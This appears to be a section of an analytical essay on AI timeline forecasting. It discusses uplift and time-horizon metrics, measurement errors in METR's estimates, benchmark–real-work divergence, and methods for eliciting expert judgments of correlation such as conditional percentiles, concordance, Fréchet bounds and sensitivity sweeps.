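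A month later, two newer AIs had reached the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four others, and none met the standard for an employee. Because every AI failed, the pass/fail result can't be correlated with any other measure. Scores on the separate criteria do vary, so they can show which AIs are closer to meeting the standard.

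Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks as AI masters them is reasonable for a test of what AI can't do yet, but it causes the average score to rise more slowly than automation does.

AIs sometimes reach the pass mark on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI passes a project if human judges decide that its work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI passed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out and that Fable 5 later passed 15.8%. Part of the increase may be due to the stronger software that the testers gave the newer AIs.

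The longest series from inside an AI company is OpenAI's. Besides the rise from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks that section 1 mentioned, it shows success on four-to-eight-hour tasks going from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026. With two lengths at each date, we can fit METR's S-curve and get a rough time horizon for real research work. Taking the middle of each range as 2.8 and 5.7 hours gives:

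| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, the horizon on OpenAI's own work was far shorter than METR's but grew almost as fast. At 80% success, it barely changed. I would not rely heavily on the 80% result, because it comes from extending a curve through two points to tasks much shorter than either.

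Even so, others have reached a similar view of the 80% horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates it at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, and about nine minutes for Google. Horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concludes that benchmarks and real work are diverging. That seems right for the 80% horizon, but a forecaster who uses the 50% horizon could find hardly any divergence at the same company.

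### Kwa's two-point calibration

Kwa thinks that rough guesses about uplift can already say something about how far away the target is. In an exchange with Lifland about his model in early 2026, he worked out an example. His model assumes that people do only the tasks AI can't, so if AI has automated a fraction $f$ of the work, the uplift is

$$U = \frac{1}{1-f}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad f = 1 - \frac{1}{U}$$

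The AI Futures Model's website gave an uplift of 1.6 for AI companies at the start of 2026, which implies 37.5% automation. Kwa supposed that automation a year earlier had been at most 20%.

In Kwa's model, the automated fraction $f$ follows an S-curve, which becomes a straight line when plotted as $\ln\frac{f}{1-f}$. Automation rose from 20% to 37.5% in a year, which on that scale is a rise from −1.39 to −0.51, or about 0.88. Kwa estimates that this rise accompanied an eightfold increase in the time horizon, or a 45-fold increase in effective compute.

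Kwa treats 95% automation of AI research as roughly equal to full automation of coding in the AI Futures Model. On the same scale 95% is 2.94, which is 3.95 more steps of 0.876. The horizon therefore has to grow by a factor of

$$8^{3.95} \approx 3{,}700$$

which takes it to about 14 years. This is much less than Lifland's median requirement of 125 years. Since 20% was the most Kwa thought AI could have automated in early 2025, the true curve could be steeper and the horizon shorter still. He concluded that forecasters should give less weight to very late dates.

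Lifland asked where the 1.6 had come from. When Kwa pointed to the website, Lifland apologised and said someone had changed the parameter to 1.8 at the last minute without updating the text.

Raising the uplift by an eighth, to 1.8, cuts the required horizon by a factor of 13. Automation is then 44.4%, or −0.22 on the straight-line scale, and the yearly step becomes 1.163, so automation reaches 95% after 2.72 steps. The horizon therefore has to grow by a factor of 288 instead of 3,700. Kwa's 14 years implies a starting horizon of about 7.7 hours (with 2,000 hours in a work-year), so the required horizon falls to about 2,200 hours, or 1.1 years.

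Other plausible inputs move it even more. The uplifts in this table span the range that Kwa uses for early 2026 in his own model:

| Uplift at start of 2026 | Horizon at 95% automation, if 20% automated a year earlier | If 10% automated a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.33 | 19 billion work-years | 8 work-years |
| 1.5 | 210 work-years | 7 work-months |
| 1.6 | 14 work-years | 3 work-months |
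| 1.8 | 1.1 work-years | 5 work-weeks |
| 2 | 4 work-months | 3 work-weeks |

The calculation divides by the difference between two guesses, so when the guesses are close together, a small error in either one greatly changes the result.

The dates are much less sensitive. If automation keeps rising by the same step each year, it reaches 95% at the end of 2029 with an uplift of 1.6 and in September 2028 with 1.8. Even the implausible horizon of 19 billion years corresponds to early 2040. (Kwa's estimate for 1.6, with horizons growing exponentially in the AI Futures Model, was before 2045.) A forecaster who extrapolates automation over time doesn't need to know the corresponding horizon, but does have to assume that the pace holds.

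### Does uplift narrow the forecast more than time horizon?

Kwa favors uplift as a metric because it is closer to what forecasters want to know. He thinks time horizon is too poorly defined to determine whether it grows superexponentially, and that all the uncertainty about horizons reduces to uncertainty about how much effective compute a given uplift needs. If uplift was low before 2025 and substantial a year later, automation must be rising steeply, and some of the slowest scenarios already look doubtful.

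Lifland doubted that uplift could narrow the forecast by much. He argued that there was very little evidence about its current level and even less about the shape of its trend. Nobody knew whether automation follows an S-curve, or whether Kwa's formula converted automation into uplift well. He found it more plausible that uplift would do as well as time horizons, or slightly better. Kwa agreed that they needed better data, and after discussing it, both thought uplift could plausibly be the better basis for forecasts by the end of 2026.

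More data is now available from a survey in which METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI multiplied the value of their work. They answered 1.3 for March 2025, looking back, and 2 for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. If we treat these answers as uplifts and repeat Kwa's calculation, the first two put 95% automation in August 2028. The last two imply much slower growth and put it in mid-2033. The estimate therefore shifts by about five years depending on whether we rely on the respondents' memories or their predictions. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial, in which developers had misjudged their own speed.

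Records of AI use don't depend on memory. In an exploratory study, METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code and had an AI estimate how long each task would have taken without help. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13. These figures are closer to upper limits on uplift, since people give AI the tasks it is good at and may use it for tasks they otherwise wouldn't have bothered to do.

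Anthropic's contributors were producing eight times as much code as before. To convert this into an uplift, METR (2026) used a model in which researchers divide their time between coding and everything else, and shift it when coding gets cheaper:

$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad 8 = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $g$ is how much faster coding has become, $\beta$ is the share of time that went to coding before AI, and $\sigma$ is how easily code can substitute for other work. (These symbols have other meanings in earlier sections.) The value of $\sigma$ is unknown, but METR points out that it hardly affects the uplift. If researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, the uplift is 1.9 when $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 2.0 when it is 1 or 2. The share of time matters far more. When $\sigma$ is 1, the uplift is $8^{\beta}$, so a share of a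 fifth gives 1.5 and a share of a half gives 2.8. These estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports that METR estimated recent progress to be twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3, and that METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

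Uplift is also hard to infer from faster progress. Kwa estimates that multiplying research labour by $U$ speeds up research by only $U^{0.1}$ to $U^{0.3}$. If extra labour alone explained the doubling at Anthropic, the uplift would have to be at least 10, five times what people report in surveys. Either Kwa's exponents are too low, or compute and better ideas accounted for much of the doubling.

As of December 2026, Kwa looks right that uplift had become large enough to make the slowest scenarios less likely. Lifland's doubts about precision have also held up, since recent estimates range from about 1.5 to 10 or more depending on the method, and they don't measure quite the same thing. Predicting the target from uplift requires less extrapolation than predicting it from time horizon, but evaluators can measure time horizon much more consistently.

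Repeating the same measurements over time would help most. Kwa suggests running several uplift studies over time, counting how many things companies automate each year, and giving older AIs the jobs people now give to newer ones. Researchers could do the last of these without waiting for new AIs to come out.

### Two rising lines

Even a good series for uplift would correlate strongly with time horizons just because both rise, as section 1 explained. The size of the effect is easy to calculate. If horizons double every four months for two years, they rise by six doublings, and the trend alone gives the readings a variance of 3 (in squared doublings). Let each AI also deviate from the trend by about half a doubling, for a variance of 0.25. The trend then makes up 3/3.25, or 92%, of the total. If a second, completely unrelated series is equally steady, the expected correlation between the two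 is

$$\sqrt{0.92} \times \sqrt{0.92} = 0.92$$

This is the same correlation that Ho and colleagues' index had with time horizons, so we can't tell from that number alone whether two measures are really linked or both just trended over the same period.

Removing both trends and comparing only the deviations avoids this, but it requires many AIs. With ten AIs and a correlation of 0.6 between the deviations, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.1 would take about 160 AIs.

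Having few AIs is dangerous in other ways. Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, tested five AIs on its own extension of GDPval, a benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations. Mercor gives these scores:

| AI | Original public tasks | Mercor's extension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
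| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.63, but without Fable 5 it is +0.70. A forecaster with these data could argue either that the public score is a good guide to performance on new tasks or that higher scores predict worse performance, depending on whether they treat Fable 5 as an outlier.

### Errors in the metric

Removing the trend creates a new difficulty, because it removes most of the real variation in the metric and leaves the measurement error behind. If the metric has true variance $V$ and its errors have variance $V_e$, an ordinary regression of the target on the metric finds, on average, not the true slope $b$ but

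$$b \times \frac{V}{V + V_e}$$

METR's confidence intervals for time horizons often extend a factor of two in each direction, which implies an error variance of about 0.26. With the trend left in, the true variance in the example above is 3.25, and the estimated slope is only 7% too low. Removing the trend reduces the true variance to 0.25 and the estimated slope to about half its correct value, so a metric with a pass-through of 1 would appear to have a pass-through of about 0.5.

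If the forecaster keeps the trend, the correlation may be spurious, but removing the trend makes the estimated slope too small. Errors that affect every AI equally do less harm, and some of METR's errors are of this kind because all the AIs attempt the same tasks. Errors in the uplift figures make the slope less certain but don't bias it, as long as they are unrelated to the metric.

METR's errors don't affect every AI equally, though. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR tried reasonable alternatives to its method and found that most of them shortened the 50% horizons of the newest AIs and left older ones nearly alone:

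- Until March 2026 the curve fit contained a mistake, a penalty on steep curves. Fixing it cut recent AIs' 50% horizons by up to 20%.
- Other curve shapes lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and can double the 80% horizons.
- Leaving out the tasks that are public takes Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7. Most of this comes from a few RE-Bench tasks on which it did very well, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
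- Human completion times are noisy. About 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of the best estimate, and 80% of the expert guesses are within a factor of four.

Noise in task lengths inflates the longest horizons, since a task that looks extremely long has probably had its length overestimated. METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, a drop of 0.65 doublings, or nearly three months of progress at the recent pace. METR's analyst is very unsure of this figure, because the added noise sometimes did nothing and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

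Counting Claude Opus 4.6 as successful on every task under 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. A few careless failures on short tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. An improvement in reliability on short tasks could therefore shorten the measured horizon.

All of these results are within METR's confidence intervals, and the choice of tasks still matters more than the choice of method. But an error that grows with capability is particularly bad for estimating dependence, because it makes the metric's trend too steep, so the target appears to respond less to each doubling than it does.

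Benchmarks also contain simpler errors. Projects write tests to check one particular fix, and OpenAI found in an audit of coding evaluations that such tests can reject other correct solutions. An AI could then lose points for work that a maintainer would have merged.

### Beyond the observed range

The data on uplift cover perhaps 20% to 50% automation, but the target is close to 100%. Kwa recognises that the remaining uncertainty lies in this gap. For his model, he assumes that the later stages of automation will be about as easy as the early ones, in that each unit of progress automates a constant share of what is left.

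We can test this by passing other S-curves through Kwa's two points. One is the cumulative bell curve, which approaches 100% faster than his logistic curve. Another is the Cauchy curve, which approaches it much more slowly and which METR tried as an alternative when fitting time horizons. These are the horizons at 95% automation, starting from 20% a year earlier:

| Curve | Uplift of 1.6 | Uplift of 1.8 |
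| --- | --- | --- |
| Bell curve | 9 work-years | 9 work-months |
| Logistic (Kwa's) | 14 work-years | 13 work-months |
| Cauchy | 7,900 work-years | 290 work-years |

All three curves fit the data exactly. The Cauchy curve describes a world in which AI quickly takes over half of the work and then faces a long series of tasks that are hard to automate. More data from the middle of the range would determine the curve's position and steepness there, but would do little to constrain its end.

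The kinds of work AIs are still bad at give some reason to worry about stubborn tasks. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, AIs did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and designing evaluations. But the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose by about as much on longer tasks as on shorter ones, so at least in that range the work wasn't getting more stubborn.

### Training aimed at the metric

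AI companies see the benchmarks that forecasters use, and they try to do well on them. If a forecaster estimates the link between benchmark scores and performance on real work from data on AIs that nobody trained for the benchmark, that estimate no longer applies once companies start training for the benchmark.

The one-factor model in section 5 shows how. There the metric had a loading of 0.9 on general capability and the target had 0.7, which gave a slope of 0.63. Suppose some companies now train hard on test-like tasks and others don't, so that the part of the metric unrelated to capability varies twice as much as before. The slope becomes

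$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.7}{0.81 + 4 \times 0.19} = 0.40$$

A forecaster who still used 0.63 would overreact to every good result. If all companies trained equally hard for the test, the slope between AIs would stay at 0.63, but the whole line would shift, so a given horizon would indicate less real ability than before. The horizon requirement would therefore be higher, and comparing AIs released in the same month would not reveal the change.

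There are signs of this in the data. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI capabilities and found it in three metrics, all focused on programming and mathematics, where companies can train on checkable tasks. Progress did not speed up on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, in a setting that recent training had not focused on, but with only about a year of earlier data, Epoch AI could easily have missed a change. Mercor's scores also fit the pattern, since every AI did worse on the extension than on the public tasks. The extension's tasks might be harder, but that wouldn't explain why Fable 5 went from last place to first.

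The outcome side can also change over time. As AI writes more open-source code, maintainers may change what they are willing to merge, and METR's developers were already choosing different kinds of tasks because they had agents to do them. Even a perfect measurement of the link in 2025 might not hold once training methods and working habits change.

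## Can experts judge the dependence, and what can be done if they cannot?

Nobody can yet measure the correlation between doubling time and horizon requirement, so a forecaster who wants to include it in a model has to rely on judgment. Risk analysts often face the same problem, and since about 1980 they have tried various ways of asking experts about dependence.

### Ways to ask

The simplest method is to ask forecasters for the coefficient: "From −1 to 1, what is the rank correlation between the doubling time of time horizons and the horizon requirement for full automation of coding?" To answer well, they need an intuitive sense of what a correlation of −0.5 looks like.

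An analyst can ask for a *conditional percentile* instead. With Lifland's April 2025 intervals, the question might be: "Suppose the doubling time turns out to be 2.5 months, your 10th percentile. At which percentile of your own distribution would you then expect the horizon requirement to be?" Clemen and Reilly convert the answer into Spearman's rank correlation with

$$E[F_H(H) \mid D=d] = \rho_s\,\big(F_D(d) - 0.5\big) + 0.5$$

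where $F_D$ and $F_H$ turn a doubling time and a requirement into percentiles. If the forecaster says the 70th percentile, which is about 71 work-years, then $0.7 = \rho_s(0.1-0.5)+0.5$ and $\rho_s$ is −0.5.

Forecasters can easily get this question wrong. One might reason that extremely fast doublings go with an extremely high requirement and answer with the 90th percentile, which implies a correlation of −1. Another might give the percentile of the median requirement, but the formula needs the average percentile. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of −0.5, the median requirement after this news is 110 work-years, which is at the 74th percentile, while the average percentile is the 69th. If the forecaster answers with the 74th, the formula gives a correlation of −0.6.

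It is also possible to ask for the chance that two quantities fall in the same order, known as the *probability of concordance*: "Imagine two futures, A and B, picked at random from your forecast. Doubling times are shorter in A. What is the chance that A also has the lower horizon requirement?" For a Gaussian copula,

$$P_c = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

so a correlation of 0.7 means a chance of about 75%. The table converts other values:

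| Correlation $\rho$ | Chance of the same order | Average percentile of the requirement if the doubling time is at its 10th |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.7 | 25% | 77th |
| −0.5 | 33% | 69th |
| 0 | 50% | 50th |
| 0.5 | 67% | 31st |
| 0.7 | 75% | 23rd |
| 0.9 | 86% | 15th |

Answers of 50%, 60% and 70% correspond to correlations of 0, 0.31 and 0.59, so someone who rounds to the nearest ten percentage points can only express the correlation very coarsely.

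A bigger difficulty is that the expert has to imagine two futures. Clemen and Reilly point out that it is natural to ask whether the lighter of two men is also the shorter, but much harder to ask about the size and temperature of a tree frog population when the species has only one, because the expert has to invent a second population. AI progress poses the same problem because it happens only once.

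The Gaussian formula also gives the chance that both quantities end up on the same side of their medians. The analyst can therefore ask, "If the doubling time turns out to be shorter than your median, what is the chance that the requirement is also below your median?" Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, think this measure deserves more attention. Ramousse, Mendoza Lugo and colleagues (2024) say there is still no agreed best method, and propose a framework based on concordance.

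### How well people do

The best-known comparison is *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000), which tested six methods of judging dependence in two experiments. According to Werner and colleagues, MBA students with basic statistical training judged pairs such as height and weight, or a stock and a market index. The methods included asking for the correlation coefficient, the probability of concordance, a rating on a seven-point verbal scale, and joint and conditional probabilities.

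Asking students directly for the correlation gave the most accurate answers. These answers varied less than the correlations derived from other methods and rarely contradicted one another, and the students found the question easier. Questions about joint probabilities, such as the chance that both quantities are in their lowest tenth, gave the least accurate answers, which were often impossible. (If each quantity has a 10% chance of being in its lowest tenth, the chance for both can't be 15%.) Experience with the variables and training in the method helped somewhat.

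An earlier pilot by Clemen and Reilly gives an idea of the size of the errors. They asked 58 business students about the monthly returns of three pairs of investments:

| Pair | Actual correlation | Average direct answer | Average from concordance | Average from conditional percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 and Dow Jones | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Chrysler and a car-industry index | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
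| Chrysler and the drug company Eli Lilly | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The students put the pairs in the right order, but individual answers were off by about 0.25 on average with every method. Answering 0.74 for every pair would have given a similar average error, 0.26, though picking that number would have required hindsight. Assuming independence would have given an average error of 0.62. Rough judgment was much better than ignoring the correlation, at least for share prices, where the sign was hardly in doubt.

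People with more training and more information don't necessarily do better. Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, worked with nine graduate students trained in statistics and five researchers. The task was to judge how sulphur dioxide from power plants related to fine particles in the air in Alabama. There were two versions of the data, one based on real measurements and one with altered correlations. The participants received large samples of both a week in advance. These were their average errors:

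| | Real correlations | Altered correlations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked for a correlation, then for ratios of correlations | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Asked for conditional probabilities | 0.43 | 0.49 |

The group that achieved 0.23 also produced the 0.49, so those participants weren't simply better judges. Morales-Nápoles and colleagues note that the real version made more physical sense. Perhaps asking for a correlation works well when people have sound intuitions about how two things relate. If so, it may work badly for the horizon requirement, where forecasters disagree even about the sign of the correlation.

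In the same experiment, people who were good at judging the uncertainty of single quantities were not necessarily good at judging dependence. Werner and colleagues cite a rainfall study with a similar result. A forecaster's good record at predicting benchmark scores is therefore only weak evidence that their estimates of correlations are accurate.

Werner and colleagues conclude that statistical questions, such as asking for a correlation, are probably easier to understand, or at least to learn, than questions about probabilities. They call this a signal rather than a strong conclusion, because most of the tests used simple pairs like height and weight. Analysts in the 53 case studies they reviewed still preferred conditional probabilities, often because their models needed them as inputs. More than a third of the case studies didn't explain how they had combined the experts' answers.

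### Combining judgments

Averaging usually makes correlation estimates more accurate. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that adding experts and adding methods can both help, with diminishing returns. When Clemen and Reilly asked the students directly for the correlation in the Chrysler and Eli Lilly question, individual answers were off by 0.32 on average, but the average answer was off by only 0.08.

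But averaging can also hide a disagreement about the sign, such as the one between Kokotajlo's escape-velocity argument and the worry about checkable tasks. If one forecaster says +0.5 and another says −0.5, the average is 0, which neither believes. Running the model with each value would be more informative.

Analysts can also give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Werner and colleagues describe a score that is 1 when an expert's estimated correlations match the true ones and falls as the estimates get further away. Timeline forecasters could take such a test on pairs of AI benchmarks. If the true correlation were 0.73, an answer of 0.4 would score 0.80 and an answer of 0 would score 0.67. But nobody can write a test question about the horizon requirement, so the test would only measure how well forecasters understand correlations between benchmarks.

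### 528 questions

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which form 528 pairs. A forecaster who spent two minutes on each pair would need almost 18 hours to judge them all, and twice that to answer in two ways and average the results. Werner and colleagues see this burden as the biggest challenge in the field. They distinguish the number of judgments from the difficulty of each one, because an expert may have to keep a complicated scenario in mind to answer a single question.

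Most of the 528 correlations probably matter very little. Clemen and Reilly's airline example starts by finding the inputs that affect profit most, which leaves four inputs and six pairs. A timeline modeller who kept the five most important parameters would have ten pairs.

Breaking a question into causes can make it easier. Werner and colleagues describe a method for extreme outcomes that Arbenz and Canestraro used with actuaries, who found it easy. Applied to time horizons, it might go like this. Suppose doubling times turn out to be in their shortest tenth. A forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the main reason is training on checkable tasks, which would give a 30% chance that the requirement is in its highest tenth. There is a 30% chance that the reason is a general advance, which would make that chance only 5%. The overall chance of such a high requirement is

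$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 22.5\%$$

compared with 10% if the two were unrelated. In a Gaussian copula, this corresponds to a correlation of about −0.3. The forecaster never had to think about a coefficient, but did have to make four guesses to get one.

### Bounds that need no coefficient

If nobody trusts the coefficient, a forecaster can still work out what the separate probabilities imply. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI reaches a one-month horizon by the end of 2028, and a 50% chance that a one-month horizon suffices for full automation of coding. The *Fréchet bounds*, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, limit the chance that both are true:

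$$\max(0,\; p+q-1) \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min(p,\,q)$$

If one statement has a 60% chance of being true and another has a 50% chance, the chance that both are true is at most 50%, because it can't exceed the chance of the less likely one. It is at least 10%, because the two probabilities add up to 110%. If the statements were independent, it would be 30%.

At 50%, AI reaches the horizon in time in every future where that horizon would be enough. At 10%, most of the futures where AI reaches the horizon in time are ones where it isn't enough, for example because companies trained hard on test-like tasks. A forecaster who is sure only of the direction of the dependence can halve the range, to 30–50% if early arrival makes it more likely that the horizon suffices, or to 10–30% if it makes that less likely.

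The bounds are less useful when many conditions must all hold. If five conditions each have an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, compared with 33% if they are independent.

*Probability bounds analysis* extends this reasoning to whole distributions. In the earlier example with Lifland's inputs, the waiting time is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. If a run needs more than 11.5 doublings and each takes more than 3.13 months, it takes more than 36 months, so every run that finishes within three years must have at most 11.5 doublings (19% probability) or a doubling time of at most 3.13 months (20%). The chance of finishing within three years can't exceed the sum, 39%, however the two inputs are related. Any other split of the 36 months gives a higher, less useful limit. A similar argument gives a lower limit. Repeating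 both calculations for every waiting time produces two curves, and the true cumulative distribution must lie between them.

| Assumption about the dependence | Chance of three years or less |
| --- | --- |
| Independence | 13% |
| Gaussian copula, correlation from −0.5 to +0.5 | 7% to 17% |
| Gaussian copula, correlation from −1 to +1 | 1% to 20% |
| None | under 1% to 39% |

The range in the last row is much wider than the one above it because it allows very strange kinds of dependence. The probability reaches 39% only if no run has both few doublings and fast ones, and every run with either finishes just in time. I doubt any forecaster believes this, but ruling it out requires further assumptions. The method's main drawback is that a range from almost zero to 39% is of little help to someone making plans.

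In the AI Futures Model, automation feeds back into the speed of research, so the same uncertain quantities enter the calculation repeatedly. A simple bounds calculation lets each quantity take a different value each time it appears, which makes the range even wider than necessary.

### Trying a range of correlations

A *sensitivity sweep* reruns the simulation with different values of the correlation to show how the result changes. It takes little effort and can show that further argument about the correlation is unnecessary. Suppose a company will start preparing if the chance of full automation within three years is above 5%. In the example, every correlation from −0.5 to +0.5 gives at least 7%, so the company can start preparing without settling on one. If its cutoff is 10%, it should prepare under independence but not at −0.5, so it would be worth asking the forecasters more questions.

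The modeller has to choose the range, and the experiments suggest it should be fairly wide. An error of 0.25 was typical for students judging familiar investments, and errors above 0.4 were common in the pollution study. If a forecaster's best guess for the correlation between doubling time and requirement is −0.2, testing values from −0.6 to +0.2 would be reasonable.

A narrow sweep can be falsely reassuring. When Clemen and Reilly changed the airline's correlations by up to 0.25, in 80% of cases the average profit stayed within 13% of its original value of about $12,400. When they searched among all valid sets of correlations, they found average profits from $6,552 to $22,049 and standard deviations from $9,493 to $45,215. Most of those sets would be unrealistic for an airline, but the wider ranges show how much a sweep's conclusion can depend on its limits.

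Sweeps also require many more simulations as the number of correlations grows. Trying three values for each of ten pairs takes 59,049 simulations, including some with impossible correlation matrices. A modeller can run fewer by moving several correlations together, for example by varying how strongly all the variables depend on general capability, but then the sweep misses cases in which some correlations rise while others fall. The sweep also covers only the kind of copula the modeller picked.

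### Conditional forecasts

A forecaster can avoid the coefficient altogether by giving separate forecasts for different readings of the metric. For example, they might put the chance of full automation of coding by the end of 2030 at 35% if AI reaches a one-month horizon by the end of 2028, and at 10% if it doesn't. With a 60% chance of reaching the horizon, the overall chance is

$$0.6 \times 0.35 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 25\%$$

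If the same forecaster had separately said 40%, at least one of the numbers would need to change.

Conditional forecasts show readers how much a result on the metric would change the forecaster's estimate, before the result is known. They can also reflect why the metric rises, which a single correlation between doubling time and requirement can't. For example, a forecaster could give the event a higher probability if a one-month horizon comes with similar gains on companies' own research tasks than if it doesn't.

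These forecasts still depend on judgment, and people judge conditional probabilities badly. In Clemen, Fischer and Winkler's experiments, asking for conditional probabilities ranked fourth for accuracy among six methods of judging dependence. People also tend to confuse a conditional probability with its inverse. In the example, AI has a 35% chance of automating coding by 2030 if it reaches the one-month horizon by 2028. The inverse, the chance that AI reached that horizon by 2028 if it has automated coding by 2030, is 0.21/0.25, or 84%. A forecaster who used 84% instead of 35% would rely far too much on the metric.

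The number of forecasts also grows quickly with each added condition. Three yes-or-no conditions require eight forecasts, and only one of the eight will apply, so nobody will be able to check the other seven.

Evaluators also have to be able to observe the conditions. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so by the end of 2028 it may not be clear whether any AI has a one-month horizon. The share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete would be easier to check, as long as the company keeps publishing it and doesn't change the tasks.
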